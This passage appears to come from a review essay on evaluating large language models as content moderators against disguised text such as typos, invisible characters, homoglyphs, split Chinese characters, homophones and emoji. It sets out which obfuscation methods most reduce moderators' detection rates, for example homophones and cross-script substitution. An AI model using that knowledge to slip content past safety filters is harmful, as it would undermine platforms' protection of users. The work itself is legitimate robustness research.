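3. Every earlier kind of filter, from word lists to BERT, failed on some of those variants.
4. A large language model also processes encoded text, cut into tokens.

It seems to follow that an LLM moderator, a language model that judges whether content breaks a policy, will fail too. But "fail" could mean any of three things:

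- There is some altered text that a person can read and the model misjudges.
- A sender can find such a text cheaply.
- The alterations that people ordinarily make cause frequent misjudgements.

Given the premises, the first conclusion is nearly certain, because no classifier is perfect and a single failure is enough to establish it. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* gives an example in which most popular models fail to read a lookalike of the digit 7 that people recognise easily.

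The second conclusion depends on how rare the failures are. Suppose 1 in 100 altered versions of a text fools the model. A sender who tries versions at random has a 63% chance of success within 100 tries and a 95% chance within 300. If only 1 in a million versions works, 300 tries give a 0.03% chance, although versions that fool the model still exist. The third conclusion can be false when the other two are true, because even at the 1-in-100 rate, someone who posts one altered version without testing it succeeds only 1% of the time.

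As with older classifiers, a sender who searches methodically for changes does better than one who guesses. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, replaced tokens in text given to six small language models. A program used the model's gradients to shortlist 50 replacements for each chosen position, then kept the one that most damaged the model's predictions. In all six models, these replacements damaged predictions more than random ones at the same positions. The replacements didn't preserve meaning and the models were old, but the comparison separates the effect of which replacements are chosen from the effect of how many are made.

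A good average score is therefore only weak evidence against the first two conclusions, and the third needs more support than a striking example of failure provides. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive models are to the form of a prompt, cites an argument for judging models by their worst result across equivalent prompts, much as Pruthi and colleagues did with older classifiers.

### From bytes to tokens

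Most large language models use a vocabulary of between 30,000 and 300,000 word pieces, or tokens, according to *Bolmo* (2025). Many build it by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text into a new token. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order.

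A vocabulary that contains all 256 possible bytes can represent any text. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) points out that this avoids out-of-vocabulary errors, and the model doesn't need the unknown token that hid altered words from older networks. Other tokenizers use bytes only for text that the rest of the vocabulary can't cover, which is called byte-level fallback. In *SMILE* (2023), adding byte-level fallback improved a model's score on social media text by 0.87 points, but it didn't help a model that had already trained on social media.

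An altered word still breaks into more pieces. This example uses the word "string" and an invented tokenizer with five merges. In the last column, a Cyrillic letter replaces the "i", and D1 and 96 are the two bytes that store the Cyrillic letter.

| Merge | string | stirng | string with a Cyrillic letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | s, t, r, i, n, g | s, t, i, r, n, g | s, t, r, D1, 96, n, g |
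| s + t | st, r, i, n, g | st, i, r, n, g | st, r, D1, 96, n, g |
| i + n | st, r, in, g | No match | No match |
| in + g | st, r, ing | No match | No match |
| r + ing | st, ring | No match | No match |
| st + ring | string | No match | No match |
| Tokens | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Real tokenizers have tens of thousands of merges, so they usually produce fewer pieces than this. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives an example from Gemma 2, a Google model. Its tokenizer encodes "string" in an ordinary sentence as token 2067, but splits "sTRIng" into tokens 485, 3475 and 8642.

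Tokenizers break only some Cyrillic letters into bytes. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) examines a word in which the tokenizer of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models, splits the Ukrainian letter "ґ" into two byte tokens. But according to *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026), modern tokenizers have learned efficient merges for Cyrillic from the web. A merge for the bytes D1 and 96 would reduce the last column from six tokens to five.

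### Putting the pieces back together

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of tokenization by changing where the tokenizer cuts the text but not the text itself. It tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 20 benchmarks. The strongest, Qwen 2.5, kept 93.4% of its normal performance with finer cuts chosen at random, and 90.8% with every character as a separate token. The weakest, OLMo 2, kept 73.1% and 62.0%. None of the models had trained on such cuts.

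The result is less reassuring outside English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that splitting text into tokens in unusual ways lowered performance on every multilingual benchmark it used, and that splitting it into single characters hurt performance substantially more than random splits for every model and task.

*From Tokens to Words* (2024) offers an explanation for the recovery. It found that models combine a word's pieces into one representation at the word's last token, in their early to middle layers. The models seem to match the pieces against an "inner lexicon" that contains more words than the tokenizer's vocabulary. If so, a missing vocabulary entry for "stirng" matters much less than a missing count did in Graham's filter, because the model has another chance to identify the word after tokenization.

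Training data should also help, because models learn from huge amounts of web text that includes typing errors and leetspeak alongside normal spellings. The forum post *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* gives a small example. The GPT-2 token "volunte" occurs mainly in rare variants and misspellings such as "volunteeers", probably because the tokenizer created it as an intermediate step in building "volunteer". Context also narrows down the intended word. In "she tied the parcel with stirng", there is little reason to read the last word as anything but "string".

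Early tests of whether language models can read altered text gave mixed results. *Word Form Matters* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that GPT-4 could accurately reconstruct heavily scrambled words. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4 models and found that larger models did better, but typing errors still affected them.

The effect also depends on the type of alteration and the language. In *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenizers affect models, homoglyphs in English text caused an average drop in performance of .11. Zero-width characters caused a drop of .24 in Persian but almost none in Chinese. The likely reason, according to the researchers, is that a misplaced zero-width character in Persian disrupts both the spacing and the way letters join.

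### An invisible character after every letter

In research on cheating, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran a much harsher test, described in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. They wanted exam questions that looked normal to students but confused a language model when someone copied them into it, so they inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every character, including spaces and punctuation. Their program picked these at random from Unicode's 256 variation selectors, which normally choose between different forms of a symbol.

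With one insertion per letter, "the" becomes six tokens, three of them noise. With three insertions per letter, noise makes up three quarters of the characters. The researchers expected this to stop the models and were surprised by how well some did on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. "Thinking" means the model generated a long chain of reasoning before it answered.

| Model | Unaltered | One insertion | Two insertions | Three insertions |
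|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8% | 66.3% | 34.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The answers are whole numbers that a model would rarely guess, so DeepSeek-Reasoner must have read most of the problems accurately. On 100 programming problems from Luogu, a Chinese competition site, its score fell from 60.8 to 40.8 with three insertions, while the score of Qwen3-30B with thinking fell from 53.2 to 0.8. Scores on the unaltered GSM8K problems differ by less than 3 percentage points across the seven rows, so a model's ordinary ability is a poor predictor of how well it will read altered text.

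Zhuo and colleagues then varied the noise, mostly with Qwen3-30B. Repeating a single invisible character lowered accuracy far less than mixing many. In what appears to be the test with three insertions, accuracy was 67.1% with one repeated character and about 2% with the full set of 256. With thinking mode off, irregular spacing also lowered accuracy, from 43.4% with exactly one insertion per character to 25.8% when the number varied between zero and two.

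Longer text made recovery harder. The researchers put background passages irrelevant to the answer in front of each problem. The passages hardly affected accuracy on clean text, but with one insertion the longest passage reduced accuracy from 43.4% to 5.2%. A Chinese version of the problems was easier for the model than the English one, perhaps because each Chinese character carries more information.

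Visible noise generally reduced accuracy more than invisible noise. Inserting one "A" after every character lowered accuracy to 3.2%, further than inserting two did. The researchers traced this oddity to the tokenizer, which often merged the inserted "A" with a neighbouring letter. When they forced the tokenizer to keep every character separate, the oddity disappeared. This is good evidence that how the tokenizer splits text affects accuracy, although a person would also struggle to read such text.

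Invisible characters do most of their damage as noise, and only a small part by splitting the text into single characters. When given clean problems one character at a time, Qwen3-30B scored 91.4%, just 2.7 points below normal, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.3%. Llama's score fell to 10.0% with one invisible character after each letter. The noise affected Llama much more than Qwen.

The models may have solved the problems by first writing out a clean copy of the text. To check, the researchers sorted the answers that Qwen3-30B gave with thinking turned off, on text with one insertion per character.

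| What the model did | Share of answers | Correct within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a correct clean copy | 22.4% | 93% |
| Wrote a clean copy with errors | 44.9% | 28% |
| Wrote no clean copy | 32.7% | 33% |

When the model copied a problem badly, it did no better than when it made no copy. The problems it could solve may also have been easier to copy, but a further experiment suggests that copying itself helps. Telling the model to remove the noise first raised its overall accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and showing it one worked example raised it to 78.8%. The same example raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 10.0% to 50.8%. Qwen3-30B also did the sorting into groups, so the shares in the table may contain errors.

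The model wrote whole words as normal tokens, even when the worked example spelled them out letter by letter. Zhuo and colleagues had expected it to copy the text by rule, skipping each noise character and taking the next letter. The model's internal representations of the clean and noisy versions also grew less alike as the text went on, whereas a fixed rule should work equally well throughout. Some of its attention heads, the parts that select which earlier tokens to use, concentrated on the real characters. The researchers hypothesize that the model filters out the noise implicitly as it processes the text.

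The experiment is harder and narrower than a moderator's task. Normalisation can remove these invisible characters before the model receives the text. The tests also covered mathematics and programming, where one misread number can make the answer wrong, whereas a moderator may recognise an insult from half its words.

### Typing errors in 2026 tests

Ordinary typing errors are closer to what a platform receives, and the newest results on them are less favourable to the models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one character in each of 10% of the words in a prompt, either replacing it with one from a neighbouring key or swapping it with the next character. They averaged their results over four benchmarks: one on reading comprehension, two on everyday reasoning, and GSM8K.

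| Model | Unaltered | Neighbouring key | Swapped characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Broken words, not longer prompts, lowered the open models' accuracy, since adding fillers such as "um" hardly changed their results. But the number of fragments alone doesn't predict how much accuracy falls. Errors imitating a bad scan split words into more pieces than swapped letters did, yet left accuracy near normal. Zhu and colleagues think those fragments had appeared in the model's training data.

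Part of the loss comes from swaps that destroy information. The program could alter numbers as well as words, and if it turns 48 into 84, a person can't recover the original either. Among GSM8K problems that four open models had solved in clean form, swaps led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when they altered a number and 33% of the time otherwise. We can learn little from the 77% figure about perturbations that leave the meaning recoverable, but 33% is still high.

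The effect of altering words also depends on whether they are needed for the task. In a test with irrelevant sentences added to the problems, altering the useful text lowered accuracy by 21.0 percentage points, while altering the same amount of irrelevant text lowered it by 2.5. Disguising the one offensive word in a comment is like altering useful text, unless the rest of the comment makes the meaning clear.

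Thinking made GPT-5.4 worse here, but it helped Qwen in the tests with invisible characters. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because each GPT-5.4 figure is based on 400 questions and has a margin of error of about 4 points. The type of alteration may also matter. Invisible characters leave every original letter in place and in order, so extra steps can recover the text, whereas replacing a letter destroys information, and further reasoning can build on a wrong guess.

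Attempts to repair the text had mixed results. When Llama 3.1 8B corrected its own input, its reading comprehension accuracy fell from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on. A spell checker recovered 30% of the reading comprehension accuracy lost to keyboard errors, but it made the mathematics results worse after swaps, when it produced wrong dictionary words. Zhuo and colleagues' instruction to write a clean copy had worked far better, probably for the same reason that thinking did.

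Moderation is a classification task, and typing errors seem to harm classification less than arithmetic. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that a 10% error rate left Qwen's results almost unchanged when it judged whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from around 40% to around 27% at the highest error rate, 70%. Reading comprehension was also fairly resistant in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but GPT-5.4 with thinking still lost 19 points on it after keyboard errors.

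Homophones, which defeat spell checkers and tables of lookalikes, had little effect on language models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) reports that homophones lowered average accuracy on Japanese text by only .004, from .609. Zhu and colleagues found practically no loss of accuracy in English. Homophones are usually real words with familiar tokens, and the context shows which word the writer meant. These tests altered exam questions, however, whereas a sender on Weibo would replace the name the censor was looking for.

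Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool that applies 68 kinds of alteration, most of them meant to preserve meaning. In preliminary results on school science questions, swapping commonly confused words left each model's accuracy almost the same, but about fifty of each model's answers changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Even doubling a space changed a few. The models may have scored the top answers almost equally on those questions, in which case any small change could alter the result. A platform's moderation model could likewise keep a stable error rate while its verdicts on borderline posts changed.

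### Reading a word and judging it

A moderator has to judge a text as well as read it, and the two abilities can come apart. Let *r* be the share of altered abusive posts that the model reads correctly, *a* the share of those that it then flags, and *b* the share that it flags among the posts it misreads. The share it catches is

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

Suppose the model reads 95% of the posts correctly and flags 80% of those, along with 30% of the ones it misreads. It catches 77.5% overall. Perfect reading would raise this to only 80%, because most of the misses are posts the model reads correctly but misjudges. It might not recognise sarcasm, or the policy might be vague about mild insults.

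An odd spelling can also change how a model judges a word it has read correctly. One model might treat "idi0t" as evasion and another might treat it as a joke. Training affects such responses without necessarily changing what the model recognises. Zheng and colleagues showed this by comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The two versions correctly repeated 90.8% and 92.0% of words split in unusual ways, and both mistook the splits for misspellings. But when whole prompts were split this way, base models produced garbled text, while instruction-trained versions replied fluently.

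A model's failure to understand altered text can look like good behaviour. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), five models almost stopped complying with harmful requests written in leetspeak, but they also failed to understand far more of them. Similarly, a moderator that flags whatever it can't read would seem robust in a test containing only abusive posts, and its errors would appear only if the test included harmless ones. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a test of Chinese moderation with altered characters, therefore checks separately for errors in reading the characters, recovering the original words and judging the content.

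## Tests of language models as moderators

The most informative tests give a model each text in both its original and altered forms, because a model that misjudges the altered version might have misjudged the original too. They also include harmless texts and check that people can still read the altered versions. Much of the recent work is on Chinese text.

### Altered Chinese characters

*SinoGlyphBench* (September 2026) meets these conditions better than earlier tests. It gives each of 980 texts from three Chinese datasets one of four labels: hostile (attacking a social group), abusive (attacking someone on other grounds), benign, or too dependent on missing context to judge. The first two labels count as harmful.

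The researchers altered characters in two ways. Decomposition writes a character's components side by side, as when 女子 stands for 好. Cross-script substitution replaces components with lookalike symbols from other scripts, such as Japanese. They kept only the altered characters whose originals they could still recognise.

In each text, the researchers marked the words that decide the label, such as an insult or the group it targets. They made one version with only those words altered, one with only the surrounding words altered, and one with both altered. In 157 of the texts, the marked words and the surrounding words contain the same number of alterable characters, so a difference in results between the first two versions is unlikely to reflect only how much of the text changed.

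In a readability test, two annotators saw 572 altered characters without context and named the originals, getting 99.13% of 1,144 answers right. This is strong evidence that single characters stay readable, but weaker evidence that whole posts do, since a reader has to decipher one altered character after another. The reported percentages imply that only about 30 of the 572 characters were cross-script. In a separate comparison of 200 pairs, however, annotators preferred the cross-script version in 148 cases and the decomposed one in 20, so there is no sign that they found the cross-script versions harder to read.

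The researchers tested twelve models from six developers and compared each verdict on an altered text with the same model's verdict on the original. Across 176,916 comparisons, accuracy fell from about 50% to 45%. For every 100 texts, about 12 correct verdicts became wrong and 7 wrong ones became correct, partly offsetting the loss.

| Words altered | Correct verdicts that stayed correct | Fall in accuracy |
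|---|---|---|
| Only those that decide the label | 77.3% | 4.4 points |
| Only the surrounding words | 81.6% | 2.1 points |
| Both | 68.3% | 8.5 points |

Altering the decisive words had a larger effect, but altering the surrounding words still changed 18.4% of the correct verdicts. Some of those verdicts were probably already borderline, like the answers in Tran's tests that changed when a space was doubled.

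With altered spelling, the share of harmful texts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and by 12.5 points when both regions were altered. The share of other texts that they wrongly flagged as harmful rose by 4.7 points.

The models also did poorly on the originals. They correctly labeled 89.4% of the benign texts but only 51.2% of the hostile and 29.6% of the abusive ones. Calling a hostile text abusive counts as an error here, although a platform might remove the post either way. Some originals already contained homophones, and the texts were hard to label. Before the researchers reconciled the labels, two annotators had an agreement score of .333, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement.

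### Reading, recovery and judgment

Each model had to return a literal transcription of the text, its reconstruction of the writer's intended message, a short interpretation and a verdict. This let the researchers find the first step that went wrong. In the main analysis, a transcription passed if it was at least 85% similar to the correct one, and a reconstructed message passed at 70%. The researchers repeated the analysis with looser and stricter thresholds.

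| First failure | Looser limits | Main setting | Stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the visible text | 16.7% | 24.8% | 33.8% |
| Recovering the message | 9.6% | 12.0% | 14.6% |
| Reaching the verdict | 38.9% | 32.8% | 26.5% |
| No failure | 34.8% | 30.4% | 25.1% |

The remaining 0.1% of answers were invalid. Judgment looks like the weakest step at the main setting, where models gave a wrong verdict on 52% of the texts they had read and recovered well enough. They also misjudged about 50% of the originals, so most of these errors probably have little to do with the altered characters. The comparison is rough, because the texts that models managed to read may differ from the rest, but it suggests that the alterations mainly interfered with the first two steps.

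The 70% limit also lets some poor recoveries through. In one published example, GPT-5.5 left several characters in pieces and treated an attack on feminists as neutral discussion. The researchers classed this as a judgment failure, although the model had not restored the message. About 15% of all answers had the right verdict despite failing at reading or recovery, so a moderator doesn't always need an accurate copy of a message to judge it correctly.

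The next table shows how the models did on the 157 balanced texts when both regions were altered. Except in the accuracy column, each figure is the share of a model's correct verdicts that stayed correct. For the last two columns, the prompt warned the model that the text might be deliberately disguised.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Decomposed | Cross-script | Decomposed, with warning | Cross-script, with warning |
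|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.2% | 98.1% | 91.5% | 97.2% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.9% | 95.2% | 85.4% | 91.9% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 69.4% | 88.2% | 76.9% | 90.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.7% | 85.6% | 66.7% | 87.1% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.5% | 83.5% | 63.3% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.0% | 83.0% | 66.7% | 85.6% | 76.8% |
| Intern-S2 Preview | 56.7% | 82.0% | 66.3% | 80.2% | 72.5% |
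| GPT-5.4 mini | 65.0% | 71.2% | 48.0% | 76.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.5% | 68.1% | 68.8% | 63.9% | 70.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1% | 63.6% | 60.6% | 65.4% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.6% | 63.3% | 62.8% | 71.9% | 58.1% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 66.2% | 51.9% | 43.3% | 75.8% | 53.5% |

Each retention figure is based on only about 100 verdicts, so its margin of error can reach 10 points, and small differences mean little. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be explained by this error. On cross-script text, the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell only from 67.2% to 65.0%, while that of GPT-5.5, the most accurate model on the originals, fell from 71.0% to 49.7%.

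Ten of the models also accept images. When given the same texts as pictures, their average retention rose from 67.0% to 74.1% for cross-script text but fell from 76.5% to 70.2% for decomposed text. The rise makes sense because cross-script symbols have the wrong code points but roughly the right shapes. With decomposed text, the model still has to put the pieces of each character together, and it may also misread the picture.

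### Homophones and emoji

The earlier Chinese tests mainly used substitutions based on sound. In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) took 4,582 sentences, half of them offensive, and replaced about 30% of the characters with homophones. In a second version, they replaced words with emoji that matched their meaning or sound. The table shows F1 averaged over the offensive and inoffensive classes. The language models received their instructions in Chinese.

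| Moderator | Plain text | Homophones | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | .300 | .003 | Not tested |
| BERT model trained to detect offensive language | .625 | .582 | .615 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | .689 | .666 | .649 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, fine-tuned | .700 | .669 | .640 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | .691 | .669 | .649 |
| GPT-4o | .796 | .727 | .754 |

The word list became almost useless, while all the trained models kept most of their performance. GPT-4o lost more than the others on homophones but still had the highest score. With instructions in English, however, it scored .764 on plain text but only .621 on emoji text.

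These scores combine missed abuse and false positives, so they don't show which increased. The check on human readers was also limited to two annotators and a few selected sentences. The annotators explained these sentences correctly, including some that GPT-4o misread. In other cases GPT-4o reached the right verdict but gave the wrong explanation.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, tested eight kinds of change on nine models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3. They used GPT-4o-mini to find the toxic words in 2,533 sentences and altered those words. Four annotators rated the altered sentences from 1 (unreadable) to 5 (fully readable), and the researchers discarded those that scored below 3. The detection rates below are averages over the nine models, which again received instructions in Chinese.

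| Change to the toxic words | Readability | Toxic sentences detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not rated | 86.2% |
| Traditional instead of simplified characters | 4.5 | 89.7% |
| Spelled out in Latin letters | 4.4 | 79.4% |
| Characters in a different order | 3.8 | 77.5% |
| Emoji | 3.9 | 73.6% |
| Characters split into components | 3.5 | 69.4% |
| Similar-looking characters | 3.7 | 69.3% |
| Only the first Latin letter of each syllable | 3.5 | 56.5% |
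| Homophones | 4.2 | 51.3% |

People could read homophones more easily than most other changes, but the models found them among the hardest to detect. They had little effect in the English and Japanese comprehension tests, but here they replaced the words that made a sentence toxic. Many Chinese homophones also produce an ordinary-looking sentence, so nothing in the text signals a second reading.

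The dataset contains harmless sentences only in plain form, so the test can't show how often models wrongly flag playful or accidental homophones. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap with 500 real comments from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. All contain words respelled by sound, but only half are offensive. In the harmless half, the respellings are mostly wordplay or typing errors.

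Every model missed at least 104 of the 250 offensive comments, but none flagged more than 38 of the harmless ones. GPT-4o missed 141 offensive comments and wrongly flagged 6 harmless ones. Models did worst when Chinese characters were replaced with other Chinese characters, and much better when they were replaced with Latin letters. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, had an F1 of .574 with Chinese replacements and .891 with Latin ones.

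The researchers did not run a separate reading test, but they removed comments that were unclear without context, and three native speakers agreed closely on which of the rest were offensive. There is no version of the comments in normal spelling to compare against. The models might have missed some of the insults even without the disguise, so the high miss rates can't be attributed entirely to it.

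### Dedicated and general moderators

In Xiao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o, a general model, beat the small model built for the task. Small models fared better in a Korean test reported in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences by sound, shape, script, word structure and added symbols. Each altered sentence combined two to four of these kinds of change.

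The tests included several small classifiers. One was based on XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, and had already been trained to detect toxic text in several languages before it was trained further.

| Further training | F1 on plain Korean | F1 on altered Korean |
|---|---|---|
| None | .793 | .568 |
| Plain Korean sentences | .951 | .537 |
| Altered Korean sentences | .963 | .896 |

Training on unaltered Korean text improved the model's score only on unaltered text, while training on altered sentences improved its scores on both kinds. The researchers altered the neutral sentences in the same way, so the model could not have scored this well by flagging every odd spelling.

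After such training, small models approached or exceeded the performance of GPT-4.1, which had received only five examples. The comparison favours the small models because the same rules produced their training and test sentences. It therefore doesn't show how they would perform on a new disguise.

Three native speakers also restored 500 of the altered sentences. They averaged 82.1 on a 0-to-100 measure of how closely the restored text matches the original, while GPT-4.1 with five examples scored 52.6 on the corresponding task. People could therefore still read most of the text, and far better than the models could. The researchers also collected 144 disguised reviews from real websites, but they did not test moderation verdicts on them. Three fine-tuned language models restored these reviews less accurately than the artificial sentences.

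Other comparisons of dedicated and general moderators don't involve altered spelling:

- In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), the games platform Roblox reports that its own moderation model beat GPT-4o at judging chatbot responses, with an F1 of .873 on one dataset.
- *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes a model with 395 million parameters that gives a verdict without any reasoning. It outperformed all the 1- and 3-billion-parameter reasoning moderators in the comparison. It also held up well when 30% of its training labels were wrong, but wrong labels are a different problem from misspelled posts.
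- *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding retrieved documents to a user's request changed 3% to 24% of moderation verdicts. OpenAI's general GPT-oss models were more stable than the dedicated Llama Guard models on requests, but GPT-oss-20B became the least stable when the models judged responses.

The last of these is more like the old trick of adding harmless words than like misspelling. Together, the results suggest that a small model can be an excellent moderator for the material it was built for, but they give no reason to expect that it will recognise a disguised word.

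The English HateCheck test of 2021 included leetspeak, but it predates the use of large language models as moderators. More recently, HateBench tested detectors on hate speech written by language models, including attempts to evade detection. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) examines whether those attacks still work as models change and whether newer moderation systems are more robust.

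### Size, reasoning and warnings

Guo and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on the RedNote comments. The larger models missed fewer insults but flagged more harmless comments. The table also gives results for models told to reason step by step before giving a verdict. The last two models in the table always reason first.

| Model | Insults missed | Harmless comments flagged | Insults missed, step by step | Harmless comments flagged, step by step |
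|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 145 | 21 | 158 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 119 | 37 | 149 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 104 | 38 | 132 | 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 132 | 16 | 146 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 6 | 157 | 6 |
| QwQ-32B | 107 | 34 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| o3-mini | 114 | 19 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Larger models did better within this one family, but they also produced more false positives. In *SinoGlyphBench*, size was a poor predictor of performance. According to their developers, Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion parameters and Intern-S2 Preview has 35 billion, yet the smaller model kept far more of its correct verdicts. DeepSeek V4 Pro is more than five times the size of V4 Flash, but their results differed by only a few points.

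Step-by-step reasoning made every model miss more insults. In one example, GPT-4o misread a disguised insult as a remark about a building sheltered from the wind, and its output justified the misreading on the grounds that there were no homophones. The Qwen models also produced fewer false positives, which suggests that they became less likely to flag anything.

Models trained to reason did slightly better. O3-mini had the highest F1, at .672, compared with .662 for Qwen2.5-72B without reasoning. In Yang and colleagues' test, the alterations lowered o3-mini's detection rate from 91.8% to 70.1%. The rate for GPT-4o, which by default does not reason before answering, fell from 81.3% to 72.6%.

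Adding a warning to the prompt had a modest effect in *SinoGlyphBench*. With both regions altered, average retention on text input rose from 77.8% to 81.2% for decomposition and from 66.7% to 70.8% for cross-script substitution. Average accuracy on the originals fell from 65.1% to 64.4%. GPT-5.4 mini gained 17 points on cross-script text, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 5, a drop within the margin of error. *SinoGlyphBench* reports accuracy and retention for each prompt but not false positives, so some of the gain may come from flagging more posts.

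They also tried adding examples of altered characters to the warning for the two Intern models, but this helped less than the warning alone. On fully altered text, average retention for decomposition was 67.0% without the warning, 78.0% with it, and 72.4% with the warning and examples.

A more specific hint for homophones is the text's pronunciation in Latin letters. Guo and colleagues found that adding it reduced GPT-4o's misses from 141 to 125 and raised its false positives from 6 to 9. A year earlier, Xiao and colleagues had considered the method ineffective. In their test, GPT-4o's score rose from .727 to .741 on homophones but fell from .796 to .763 on plain text. A platform would therefore do better to add the pronunciation only when it suspects that a text is disguised.

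The nine models in Yang and colleagues' test detected more of the altered sentences with instructions in Chinese (70.8%) than in English (58.3%). The Chinese instructions also worked better on unaltered text, so switching to them is an easy improvement, though detection rates alone don't measure the effect on false positives.

Teaching a model with a few examples can cause many more false positives. Yang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini with ten examples of each kind of text change, and separately fine-tuned it on 10 to 40 examples. They measured false positives on harmless sentences in plain spelling.

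| GPT-4o-mini | Split characters detected | First letters detected | Emoji detected | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 59.0% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 2.7% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 87.1% | 92.5% | 88.4% | 4.0% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 examples | 98.1% | 98.6% | 95.1% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuned on 40 examples | 99.4% | 99.2% | 96.7% | 31.3% |

The fine-tuned models catch most toxic posts, but the last column shows that they also flag many harmless ones. If 100 of every 10,000 posts on a platform were toxic and all 100 contained split characters, the model fine-tuned on 10 examples would catch 98 of them and also flag about 3,000 harmless posts. The same model without fine-tuning would catch 59 and flag about 270 harmless posts.

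Examples in the prompt seem to offer a much better trade-off, but the 4.0% figure doesn't cover harmless posts with altered spelling. Native speakers found that even with examples in the prompt, the model misinterpreted between 30% and 73% of the disguised texts, depending on the kind of change. It had apparently learned to treat strange spelling as a sign of toxicity. After fine-tuning, it even flagged an emoji-filled sentence praising someone for running five kilometres a day.

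Lee and colleagues' Korean classifiers avoided this problem on plain text, probably because they were trained on thousands of altered sentences, half of them harmless. Many of their training examples therefore contained odd spelling but no abuse.

None of these tests covers the frontier models of autumn 2026. The newest models in *SinoGlyphBench* include GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the other tests on altered text used models from 2025 or earlier. These results are a poor basis for estimating a newer model's performance, since models tested on the same cross-script texts kept from 43% to 92% of their correct verdicts.
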